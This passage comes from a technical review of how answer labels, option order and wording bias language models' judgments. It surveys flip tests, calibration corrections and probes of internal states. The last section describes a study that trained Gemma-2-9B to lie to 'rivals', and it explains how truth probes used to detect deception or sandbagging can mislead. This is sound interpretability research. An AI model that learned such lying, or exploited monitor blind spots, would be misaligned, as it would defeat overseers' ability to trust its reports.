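Sonnet 4.5 looks extremely negative when the answer labels are words, but it affirmed and rejected about equally often when they were letters. It was apparently drawn to the word "no" rather than to rejecting what it was asked. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the reverse pattern. Its flip contrast is close to zero, so an ordinary test would find almost nothing wrong, but with letters it gave the affirming answer in 71% of trials. Huang's figures imply that Luna answered yes 57% of the time when asked whether it approved of an action and 85% of the time when asked whether it opposed the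 same action.

A yes/no test can't separate the word pull from the verdict attachment, even if it asks every question in both wordings and both orders. Balancing the order removes the position pull, but the test measures only the sum of the other two effects. For Luna, that sum is −0.03. If Luna's verdict attachment is as strong with words as with letters, it must also have a word pull of about −0.45, toward "no", that nearly cancels the attachment.

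One of Huang's other results counts against that explanation. With labels closer to real yes/no words, Luna's label pull had the opposite sign to Sonnet 4.5's, but a model with a strong hidden pull toward "no" should have resembled Sonnet 4.5. So using substitute labels may have brought out some of Luna's tendency to affirm. This tendency isn't limited to "A" and "B", since it ranged from +0.16 to +0.42 across all five pairs of labels that Huang tested in this way and every reasoning setting.

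The choice of "approve" and "oppose" matters too. Huang repeated the whole test on three configurations with questions rewritten in Cheung and colleagues' style, so that each version of a question proposed a different course of action. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with the numerals 1 and 2, and the uncertainty intervals for both new figures included zero. With ordinary words, Luna's answers began to lean toward "no", as the sum of word pull and verdict attachment went from −0.03 to −0.29.

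One possible reason is that "approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites. Someone torn about a lifeboat dilemma could approve of an action because it saves lives and oppose it because it kills someone, and would then honestly answer yes to both questions. Whatever the reason, +0.42 describes Luna's answers to one kind of question and may not describe the model in general. GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern in the table, but Huang did not repeat the test on it with rewritten questions.

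Arbitrary labels also introduced biases. Sonnet 4.5 chose one of the two letters about 70% of the time whatever it stood for, although this figure comes from only 11 dilemmas. Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning off had a pull of 0.32 toward one letter but only 0.01 toward one numeral. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral choices. Using letters without swapping what they stand for may therefore replace one bias with another.

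The huge number of trials does little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of dilemmas. More trials measure more precisely how a model responds to the lifeboat question, but they don't show how it would respond to a different question. Huang's intervals therefore treat the dilemmas as the sample, and there are at most 18 of them. In a simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 90% of the time. Small effects are therefore doubtful, but large ones are much harder to dismiss. The existence of form effects in general is also much harder to dismiss, because 139 of the 276 estimates in Huang's main results had intervals that excluded zero, when chance alone would produce about 14.

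### What reasoning changes

Letting the models reason before answering reduced the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's flip contrast moved 0.70 closer to zero. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-3.5 was much less sensitive to "yes" and "no" once it had solved the problem.

But reasoning did not affect every pull equally. At the maximum reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position pull shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but it kept its word pull. For Luna, the flip contrast alone would not have shown the effect of reasoning. As Luna's reasoning setting rose from none to low to high, its flip contrast hardly changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22.

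The name of a reasoning setting is also a poor guide to how much the model reasons. With reasoning set to low, Sonnet 4.6 did not reason on 96.5% of calls, so a comparison between "reasoning off" and "reasoning low" could find no effect because the model hardly ever reasoned in either condition.

### Graded ratings and close calls

The flip contrast depends on the dilemmas as well as the model, because a mild bias toward "no" rarely changes a firm answer. Label bias likewise does little harm on easy factual questions. To find out which dilemmas were close calls for each model, Huang needed a measure of the model's opinion that did not use yes/no answers.

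The experiment therefore also asked the models to rate how acceptable each course of action was, for example from 0 to 10. Huang averaged the difference between the ratings of the two courses over 24 versions of the question, with different scales and wordings, and rescaled it to run from −1 to +1. This gives the graded stance θ, which is near zero for a close call. Huang then fitted a model in which the pull shifts the stance up in one version of the flip pair and down in the other:

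p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The size of the pull is m, in the same units as θ, and s controls how sharply the answers change as the stance changes. When s is small, even a slight preference produces nearly the same answer every time.

For a made-up model with m = −0.2 and s = 0.2, a dilemma with θ = 0 gives a p₊ of 27% and a p₋ of 73%, so b is −0.46. A dilemma with θ = 0.8 gives a p₊ of 95% and a p₋ of 99%, so b is only −0.04. The pull is equally strong in both cases, but a test that used only dilemmas like the second would barely detect it.

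Near-zero contrasts in Huang's data have different causes. For GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close, so a pull toward either word could easily have shown up, but the fitted m was only −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. This result applies only to the words "yes" and "no", because the same model did lean toward affirming when it answered with letters. For Gemini 3 Flash, just three dilemmas were close, and the fit suggests a sizable pull toward "no" and a weaker one toward the first option, which partly offset each other in the usual order. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive that the data hardly constrain estimates of its biases.

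Wording also affects the ratings. Different versions of the rating question typically moved a model's θ for a dilemma by 0.10 to 0.21 on a two-unit scale. These shifts are small compared with a contrast of −0.91, so the ratings are a usable reference point.

Huang also tested whether the fitted values carry over to ten new dilemmas, using Haiku 4.5's ratings of those dilemmas to predict the model's average biases before collecting any yes/no answers. The predicted word pull was −0.44 and the observed pull was −0.49. The predicted position pull was −0.37 and the observed pull was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. Reusing the old average position pull would have done better than the fitted prediction. The biases seem to extend beyond the original dilemmas, at least for this model, but the formula doesn't reliably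 predict which new dilemmas they will affect.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

An experimenter can also avoid any effect of the labels by not using them. Huang asked the models to state in their own words what they would do, and told them not to answer with yes, no or a letter. Two other models then read each answer and recorded the chosen course of action, if there was one.

The models rarely avoided taking sides. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, which came from 21 of the 23 configurations. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and they never recorded opposite decisions in the 22,471 cases where both saw one. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had made a decision.

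With this method, the judge has to output a label instead of the model under test. Judge models can have label biases too, but the task here was so easy that bias had little chance to affect the decisions. Huang reversed the order of the judge's options in 2,257 cases and gave it neutral labels in 1,123, and no decision changed to its opposite. If the answers were vaguer or the judge's question were harder, the order and wording of the labels might affect its decisions more.

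Across dilemmas, the free-text decisions also had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded ratings and 0.87 with the stance z from the paired yes/no questions. This is good evidence that the three methods rank the dilemmas similarly. But a correlation, like AUROC, stays the same when a constant is added to every score, so the free-text answers could still have a general lean. Omission bias, for example, is a preference for a course of action rather than a word, so a model could express it in its own sentences.

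### Questions with a right answer

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so Huang's method can show that two answers contradict each other but not which of them is wrong. Some apparent contradictions may also be genuine ambivalence, as the lifeboat example suggests. Logic questions avoid this problem because they have correct answers. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models what follows from sentences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For instance, if someone must be at the party, then it is probable that they will be there.

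Hasan and colleagues measured bias as accuracy on questions whose right answer was "yes" minus accuracy on questions whose right answer was "no", which puts it on the same scale as Huang's b. It ranged from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen3 model, which said "yes" to almost everything. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50% on both kinds of question. So the bias also occurs on questions with a right answer, where ambivalence can't explain it, though its direction varies from model to model.

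The bias may also vary from task to task. GPT-5.4 mini had a bias of −0.34 on these logic questions, whereas its flip contrast on Huang's dilemmas was +0.01 without reasoning and positive at both higher settings. The two studies used different settings and prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a correction estimated on one set of questions may not suit another. Hasan and colleagues used only "yes" and "no" as labels, so their figures don't show whether the models were drawn to the word or to the verdict.

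Hasan and colleagues' results show that a model's answers can depend heavily on how an experimenter reverses a question. "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?" have the same literal meaning, and the researchers scored both with the same answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of questions with negative adjectives such as "incorrect" and to 84.5% of those with "not". People often hear "Is it not correct that…?" as an invitation to agree, and the model may have read it that way too. A flip pair built on that wording would show a large bias toward "yes" that has little to do with the answer label.

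## Can label bias be corrected without changing the labels?

If label bias adds the same amount b to every score, an experimenter can keep the original labels, estimate b and subtract it:

corrected D = D − b̂

Here b̂ is the estimate, and the difficulty lies in getting a good one.

Even a perfect estimate of the label bias can only remove that bias, not strengthen a weak link between judgment and label, such as the one Jang and colleagues found when "No" meant correct.

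### Contextual calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, introduced an early method of this kind, contextual calibration, for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their prompts contained a few solved examples, such as film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new review. GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that were frequent among the examples or came near the end of the prompt, and it also favored words that are common in its training data. The method estimates the combined effect for a given prompt:

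1. Keep the prompt, but replace the new review with text that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, although "N/A" is not a positive review.
3. For each real review, divide each label's probability by the one recorded in step 2, and choose the label with the larger result.

Suppose a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Dividing these by the probabilities for "N/A" gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative". This division is the same as subtracting log(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, from every D. The method assumes that s is zero for "N/A", so its score is just b.

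The gains were sometimes large. When the biggest GPT-3 model sorted news stories into four topics without any examples, calibration raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. But on RTE, the entailment dataset that Webson and Pavlick used, accuracy stayed at 57.8%.

### When an empty input is a poor guide

Contextual calibration can fail on tasks that compare two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested it on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both, the two texts are identical, and the model tends to conclude that they match. The input that should have no content then has a nonzero s, so b̂ includes part of that judgment. Calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%.

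*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes replacing "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, which also captures any bias from the subject's vocabulary. This did somewhat better on QNLI, at 65.6%, but was still much worse than no correction. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model finds accidental connections between the random words.

*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) ran a broader test, with ten models and 279 tasks. Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made label bias substantially worse in models trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning a model on 16 examples raised accuracy far more than either calibration method. This makes sense because training changes the model's weights, which can strengthen g or the judgment itself.

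### Averaging over real questions

Zhou and colleagues' alternative, batch calibration, uses the average score over real inputs as b̂. If the correct answer is "yes" for half of the inputs, the g·s terms cancel and the average D is approximately b. The method needs no answer key, and about ten inputs were enough for good results. Batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy over 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. Batch calibration also raised the average for the larger PaLM 2-L, but lowered accuracy on three of the tasks.

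The estimate is wrong if the right answers are unbalanced. Only 16% of the cancer patients in Zhan and colleagues' study died, so the average of s was 0.16 − 0.84 = −0.68. For an unbiased model with g = 1, batch calibration would treat this average as bias and add 0.68 to every D. Accuracy would then fall from 84% to 68%.

Bhatt and Ivanova compared an estimate from an empty input with an average over real questions in 16 open-weight models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. They wrote two sets of yes/no questions, each with equal numbers of both answers. One set is about general properties ("Does an iguana bask in the sun?"). In the other, each question follows a sentence of context, as in "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?"

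They measured bias as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers. Without examples in the prompt, all four model families leaned toward "yes" on the property questions, but three leaned toward "no" on the context questions. Adding two examples also reversed the direction of the bias in some families. The bias was usually smaller in models trained to follow instructions. So b depends on the questions and the prompt as well as on the model.

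The first correction, called Generic, removes the prompt altogether. It reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" right after the marker that begins a text, and subtracts their logarithms from the scores for each question. The second, called Specific, computes a term c from 80% of the questions and applies it to the other 20%, rotating until every question has had its turn:

c = ½ [average log P("yes") − average log P("no")]

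Subtracting c from the "yes" score and adding it to the "no" score lowers D by 2c, which is its average. (Bhatt and Ivanova's text has these signs the other way round, but that would double the bias, and their results show that it nearly disappeared.)

The table shows how much of the average bias remained. Zero means the correction removed it completely, and a negative number means the correction created a bias in the opposite direction. The accuracy changes are relative to the original accuracy.

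| Questions | Bias left, Generic | Bias left, Specific | Accuracy, Generic | Accuracy, Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties, no examples | −51% | −2% | −13.1% | +1.4% |
| Properties, two examples | 44% | 7% | +2.1% | +7.2% |
| Context, no examples | −36% | 9% | −6.1% | +2.1% |
| Context, two examples | −108% | −6% | −0.9% | +5.3% |

In the last row, Generic replaced the original bias with an equally large one in the other direction. This failure differs from the one on QNLI, where the empty input carried a meaning. Here the empty input is so unlike a real question that it gives a different b from the one that applies to real questions. A model's tendency to begin a text with "Yes" is weak evidence of how it will answer a question about iguanas.

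### Moving the options between letters

In multiple-choice tests, researchers can estimate label bias without an empty input or balanced answers. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% when the right answer was always option A and 41.2% when it was always option D. Their correction, PriDe, estimates the model's preference for each letter by moving the answer options between letters.

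With two options, let D be the logit of "A" minus that of "B". Leaving out the noise, D is g + b when the right option is at A and −g + b when it is at B. The average of the two is b. With more options, PriDe works as follows:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one several times, rotating the options so that each appears once at every letter.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option contributes once to every letter's average, so the options' content adds the same amount to each and only the preference for letters remains.
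3. Turn these averages into probabilities with the softmax function, and average them over the sample.
4. Ask each remaining question once, and divide its letter probabilities by the result.

On a four-option test, this takes about 1.15 calls per question, compared with 4 for rotating every question. The estimate combines label bias with position bias, since A is always the first option, but the correction doesn't need to separate them. The correction assumes that the preference is the same for every question and every order. Zheng and colleagues found that estimates carried over fairly well between subjects, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

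Experimenters cannot apply PriDe directly to an ordinary yes/no question, because they cannot swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" without reversing the question or redefining the words.

### Skewed answers and flipped answers

Removing a model's preference for certain letters does not make its answers consistent. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks, asking every question once in each rotation of its answer options. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of questions where the model's chosen option changes with the order, and the skew, which is how unevenly the model's answers to those questions are spread across the letters.

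If a model always chooses the same option, its answers land once on every letter as the option moves. Only questions that flip can therefore make the overall letter counts uneven, and this gives an exact formula:

standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers = flip rate × skew

A model with a flip rate of 40% and a skew of 0.05 has the same bias score, 0.02, as a model with a flip rate of 10% and a skew of 0.20.

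On questions with at least three options, PriDe typically lowered the skew by about a third but left the flip rate almost unchanged, because about 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. It still made accuracy depend less on which letter marked the right answer, reducing the gap between the best and worst letters from 16.7 to 9.6 points. As a check, Ok and colleagues shuffled the estimated preferences among the letters before dividing them out, and this made the skew worse.

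In the one-line model, flips may remain because subtracting b doesn't remove e. The bias b pushes every answer toward the same letter, while e can differ between orders and push either way. For example, in a two-option test with g = 0.25, b = 0.5 and independent noise in each order, the language model would choose its favored letter 69% of the time and flip on 55% of questions. Subtracting b would reduce its choice of that letter to 50%, but it would still flip on 48% of questions.

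The flips are concentrated on questions where the model's top two options have similar probabilities, and more accurate models flip much less.

Reducing flips requires reducing e. One way is to ask each question in a given order and in reverse, then multiply the two probabilities for each option. This removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 0.5 for PriDe. However, the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, so much of the added consistency was in wrong answers. Combining two orders also does little for a weak link. If the noise is independent between orders, combining them multiplies the ratio of g to the noise by √2, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to 64%.

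Newer commercial models may have little letter bias left to remove. Ok and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra on 535 questions and detected none, although their conservative test could have missed a small bias. Reordering the options changed 1.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, and repeating the identical prompt changed 1.7%. The figures for GPT-6 Luna were 21.0% and 16.8%, so most of its inconsistency did not come from the order.

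### Separating a preferred slot from recognizable content

Letter bias can also make a model seem to have an ability it lacks. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the four answer options from a Ukrainian exam for judges but hid the questions, to see whether they could recognize the right answer from its wording. The test used 8,128 items that Claude Haiku 4.5 had mostly failed to answer this way.

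Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected from guessing, but it chose A on 92% of items, and A was correct on 29% of all items. A model that chose each slot as often as Llama did, but ignored the options' content, would be expected to score 28.7%. This figure comes from multiplying how often Llama chose each slot by how often that slot held the right answer, then adding the results. Almost all of Llama's margin over guessing therefore came from its preference for A. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, compared with the 25.0% expected from its slot choices alone, so it was recognizing right answers.

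Ovcharov also used a stricter test on 400 items, placing the right answer in each of the four slots in turn. If a model ignores content, its accuracy with the right answer in a given slot equals how often it chooses that slot. The four accuracies then add up to 100% and average 25%, however strong its preference for particular slots. Any average above 25% must come from the content, and this average is the position-free estimate.

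Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% when the right answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. Averaging its accuracy across the four positions gives a position-free estimate of 35.7%. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference and an estimate of 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro had an estimate of 27.1%, which was not clearly different from chance.

Averaging over the slots prevents the bias b from inflating a score, but b still causes errors. The biased model in the one-line example would average 58% over the two slots, compared with 84% without the bias. Sonnet 4.6's score of 35.7% may therefore understate how often it could recognize the right answer.

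## Where in the model does the label take effect, and do probes avoid it?

Calibration adjusts the scores of the answer labels, so it cannot recover a judgment that the labels barely reflect. Researchers can try to bypass the labels with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states. This works only if the model represents the judgment somewhere separately from the word that will express it. Experiments on small open-weight models suggest that it does, but a probe trained in the usual way can still pick up the label along with the judgment.

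### Choosing an option, then finding its letter

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for the point at which a model selects its answer to a multiple-choice question. They gave Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B 2,365 school science questions with four options each. Every prompt ended with "Answer: (", so the next token would be a letter.

Their main tool was a winner-identity probe, a linear classifier that predicts from a single internal state which of the four options wins. They trained one for each layer at several places in the prompt. At the line break after the last option, which comes before the word "Answer", the probes could already identify the winner in the middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", their accuracy was poor until the later layers, where it rose sharply.

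This doesn't yet show whether the probe picked up the answer's position or its letter, because in an ordinary prompt the first option is always A. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, so the first option might be labeled C. They tested the old probes on these prompts without retraining them.

| Where the probe was applied | Scored on the winner's place in the list | Scored on the winner's new letter |
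|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Strong in the middle layers | Poor in every layer |
| "Answer: (" | Poor close to the answer | Near perfect in the late layers |

The model therefore seems to select an option first and match it to its letter only when it is about to answer. This matching step is called binding. If so, changing the letters should affect only the binding and not which option the model selects.

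Wong and colleagues also tested whether these signals influence the answer, using activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run of the model into another. They paired each prompt with an altered version that had a different right letter, and measured how much of the original answer's logit the copying restored:

faithfulness = (patched logit − altered logit) / (original logit − altered logit)

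A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means full restoration. Copying the part of the state that the winner probe uses had almost no effect at the line break but a large effect at the final "(". So the signal at the line break predicts the winner but doesn't directly control which letter the model outputs.

Another early signal does affect the answer. After each option, the model's state contains a score for whether that option is correct. Wong and colleagues took prompts where two options had exchanged letters and changed only this score, giving the option that now had the original answer's letter the score of a correct answer. That restored 87% of the original answer's logit difference in Llama and 45% in Qwen. The models apparently use these scores to choose, although both are small and the experiment used only one prompt format.

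### The same case under different instructions

An ordinary yes/no question has no list of options to relabel. Jang and colleagues instead kept the question fixed and changed the instruction for answering it. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about math, science and general knowledge, then judged whether their own answers were correct. One instruction asked for "Yes" or "No", while others asked for letters, digits or a short sentence, or reversed the usual meanings of "Yes" and "No".

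The researchers measured the judgment with a linear readout, a kind of probe that gives each case the score

score = w·h

Here h is the final-layer state just before the model answers. The vector w is the average state for correct answers minus the average state for incorrect ones, after standardization. They fitted w under the ordinary "Yes" or "No" instruction and then applied it unchanged under the other instructions.

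Changing only the symbols made little difference. When the labels were "A" and "B", the same letters swapped, or sentences, the old readout's AUROC was on average 0.009 below that of a readout fitted to the new format. The old readout's AUROC was 0.815 with "Yes" and "No" and between 0.792 and 0.816 in six other formats.

Changing what the labels meant lowered AUROC much more, as the table shows. The isolated judgment is a corrected version of the old readout.

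| Instruction | Old readout | Isolated judgment | Readout fitted to this instruction | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| "False" means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| "0" means correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

A newly fitted readout reached at least 0.803 under every instruction, so the state still contained the information, but the old w was no longer the right direction for reading it. The digit "0" did little harm, perhaps because it is less strongly associated with "incorrect" than "No" or "False" is.

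The verdict and the old readout often failed in different models. When Qwen2.5-14B was asked whether its trivia answers were incorrect, its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.853, almost the same as under the ordinary question, but the readout's AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.174. The model had correctly switched from "Yes" to "No" for its good answers, and the readout's scores had largely reversed too. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts fell to 0.351, which suggests that the model often ignored the negation, while the readout stayed at 0.733. Across models and datasets, the readout tended to fall most where the model followed the reversed instruction best.

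### Removing what depends on the instruction

The readout fails in this way because it mixes the model's judgment with the word it is about to output. In a simplified example, the model's state consists of two numbers, j and y. The number j is +1 if the model judges the answer correct and −1 if not, and y is +1 if the model is about to output "Yes" and −1 if it is about to output "No".

Under the ordinary instruction, the judgment j and the yes-or-no answer y always agree, so a readout fitted under that instruction gives them equal weight. Its score is j + y, which is 2 for good answers and −2 for bad ones. When "No" means correct, y equals −j and every score is 0, so the readout is useless even though the judgment is still perfect. A readout of j alone would work under both instructions.

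To find the part to ignore, we can compare the same case under the two instructions. Subtracting one state from the other cancels j and leaves (0, 2j), which lies entirely along y. Jang and colleagues did the same with real states. For each case i and pair of instructions a and b, they computed

hᵢ(a) − hᵢ(b)

They subtracted the average difference and used singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. They kept typically eight directions, out of the thousands in a model's state, as the columns of a matrix E. These directions span what they call the expression subspace. The corrected readout is

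w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

where I is the identity matrix. EEᵀw is the part of w that lies inside the subspace, and the formula subtracts it. In the two-number example, w is (1, 1), E is (0, 1) and w′ is (1, 0), so only the judgment remains.

With this correction, AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.781 when "No" meant correct and from 0.650 to 0.802 under the negated question. The gains were larger on two other tasks with negated questions, from 0.504 to 0.827 for judging whether one sentence follows from another and from 0.480 to 0.891 for judging whether a response is safe. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not raise AUROC. About half of w's squared length lay inside the subspace, yet removing that half left the score under the ordinary instruction almost unchanged, at 0.818. Similarly, in the example, j alone ranks the cases as well as j + y does when the two always agree.

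The method's title calls the subspace "label-free" because finding E requires no answer key. Fitting w does require one. The researchers kept the four instructions in the table out of the data for E, but they included negated questions from the other two tasks. Without those questions, the correction raised AUROC under the negated question only to 0.733. So E has to come from instructions that change the meaning of the labels as well as their appearance.

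An experimenter with an answer key may not need the subspace. One readout was fitted on both cases where "A" meant correct and cases where "B" did. It scored 0.789 when "No" meant correct and 0.794 when the question was negated, about as good as the isolated judgment.

The loss also depends on the type of probe. The small loss of 0.009 applies to a readout made from the difference between two averages. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which can fit finer details of the training data unless a penalty keeps its weights small, and a change of symbols can damage such a probe badly. Jang and colleagues tried several penalty strengths. At a common default setting, the probe had an AUROC of 0.79 with the "Yes" and "No" labels it was trained on, 0.69 with "A" and "B", and 0.62 with those letters swapped.

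### Early judgment and late disruption

Jang and colleagues fitted the readout again at five depths in the models. The table gives the AUROC at each.

| Depth | "Yes" means correct | "No" means correct | Negated question | Isolated judgment, negated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.702 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| 75% | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.818 |
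| 90% | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.811 |
| Final layer | 0.815 | 0.640 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

Halfway through the model, the judgment is already readable and the instruction makes almost no difference. The disruption appears by 75% of the depth and grows in later layers.

The judgment also comes early in the prompt. A readout had an AUROC of 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer, 0.812 after the question asking whether that answer was correct, and 0.818 just before the verdict. The model had not yet read which labels to use when the readout reached 0.812.

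These results fit the decide-then-bind account, although they come from different models and a different kind of task. An intervention by Jang and colleagues also supports this account. They added the readout direction to the models' states and measured how far the logits moved toward the label for "correct". Halfway through the model, the shift was similar whether "A" meant correct (0.61) or "B" did (0.49). At 75% of the depth, the shifts were 1.30 and 0.46. At 90%, the shift was slightly negative when "B" meant correct. The direction apparently represents "correct" in the middle of the model and becomes tied to particular labels in later layers.

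A probe at mid-depth should therefore avoid most of the label's effect, though with a slightly lower AUROC. But the best layer depends on the task, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes almost always ranked false negated statements as more likely to be true than true ones. This problem went away in the middle layers. Probes for arithmetic became accurate only in much later layers, so a layer that works for factual statements may be too early for arithmetic.

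### Four label pairs, one kind of right answer

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang found a larger gap between what probes recover and what models answer, using 80 questions with premises that contradict common sense. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, linear probes recovered the answer that the premises support with at least about 97% accuracy, while the models' own yes/no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models often encode the right answer but fail to express it.

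They compared the four label pairs mentioned earlier to test whether the choice of words caused the low accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was about 19% with "Yes" and "No", 33% with "True" and "False", 29% with the Chinese equivalents, and 38% with "A" and "B". All four are far below the probe's 97%, so the problem seems not to depend on the choice of words.

The design allows a much weaker conclusion. In all four versions, the right answer was always the affirmative option and came first, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored 0%. (The 50% given earlier for a constant answer applies to Ding and Zhang's main test, where 47.5% of the right answers were "yes".) The low scores could therefore come from common sense, from a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes, or from a preference for the last option.

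Swapping the words for letters makes it unlikely that a pull toward the token "No" caused the whole failure, because the model also failed when the "no" answer was labelled "B". The swap can't separate the other explanations, and the letter version still defined "A" as "Yes, c causes e" and "B" as "No, c does not cause e". To separate them, Ding and Zhang would have needed questions whose right answer was "no" and a version with the options in reverse order. A model that relied on common sense would do badly on both "yes" and "no" questions, whereas one that tended to reject the causal claim would do badly on the "yes" questions and well on the "no" questions.

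The main test included both kinds, and Qwen2.5-7B got 50% of them right while answering "yes" 70% of the time. The questions contradict common sense by design, so if the model had consistently relied on common sense, its accuracy would have been close to zero. Its answers on this test were nearly unrelated to the premises.

The model scored almost perfectly in another format, which asked it to choose between "c causes e" as option A and "e causes c" as option B. A was again always the right answer. A fixed preference for A cannot explain both results, because the same model chose A only 38% of the time in the earlier letter version. But the new question may be easier. In a story where smoking prevents lung cancer, it is also common sense that smoking affects cancer and not the reverse, so a model could choose the right direction without accepting the premise.

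The probe results are also open to doubt. Ding and Zhang trained the probe on pairs of prompts that asked whether c causes e and whether e causes c. They acknowledge that its target was partly mixed up with the format of the question, so a probe could do well by recognizing which direction the question asked about. On a more tightly controlled set of items, which they regard as better evidence, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B was always right, but so were the model's stated answers, which left no gap between the two to explain. Probes trained on one wording of the main questions also averaged only 67% accuracy on other wordings.

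Jang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a model's judgment can be readable even when its answers express it poorly, because they compared the same cases under several instructions and did not use the test instructions to build their method. They also fitted a readout to the models' own ordinary verdicts. When a negated question made a model contradict itself, the isolated version of this readout recovered the original verdict with an AUROC of 0.953.

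### Truth, or something that usually goes with it

Before these experiments, Burns and colleagues (2023) had proposed a probe meant to read truth directly from a model's states without an answer key, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They completed each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trained the probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1 and are not both close to one half. Before training, they subtracted the average state for each ending, so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting the word.

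Farquhar and colleagues (2023) replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that many features besides truth meet these conditions. When they randomly added "banana" or "shed" to each question, the probe could end up detecting which word they had added. It could also detect the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt.

Training a probe with an answer key keeps it from learning random words, but it can still learn a feature that always agrees with the truth in the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly such a feature can mislead. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so the output letter does not reveal the answer.

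With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either one. With rivals they are opposites. If we score one probe against both, then

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the called-for answer = 1

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 when used to detect the truth on rival trials. Someone using that probe to look for deception or sandbagging might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth. But a probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same internal states.

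Arbitrary labels did not prevent this error, because the answer was no longer tied to a particular word but still matched the truth. The training data also had to include cases where the answer and the truth differ. That requires known examples of lying, which an experimenter may not have. The better probe also had about twice as much training data, and since the prompt states the bit, the probe may have just found a copy of it.

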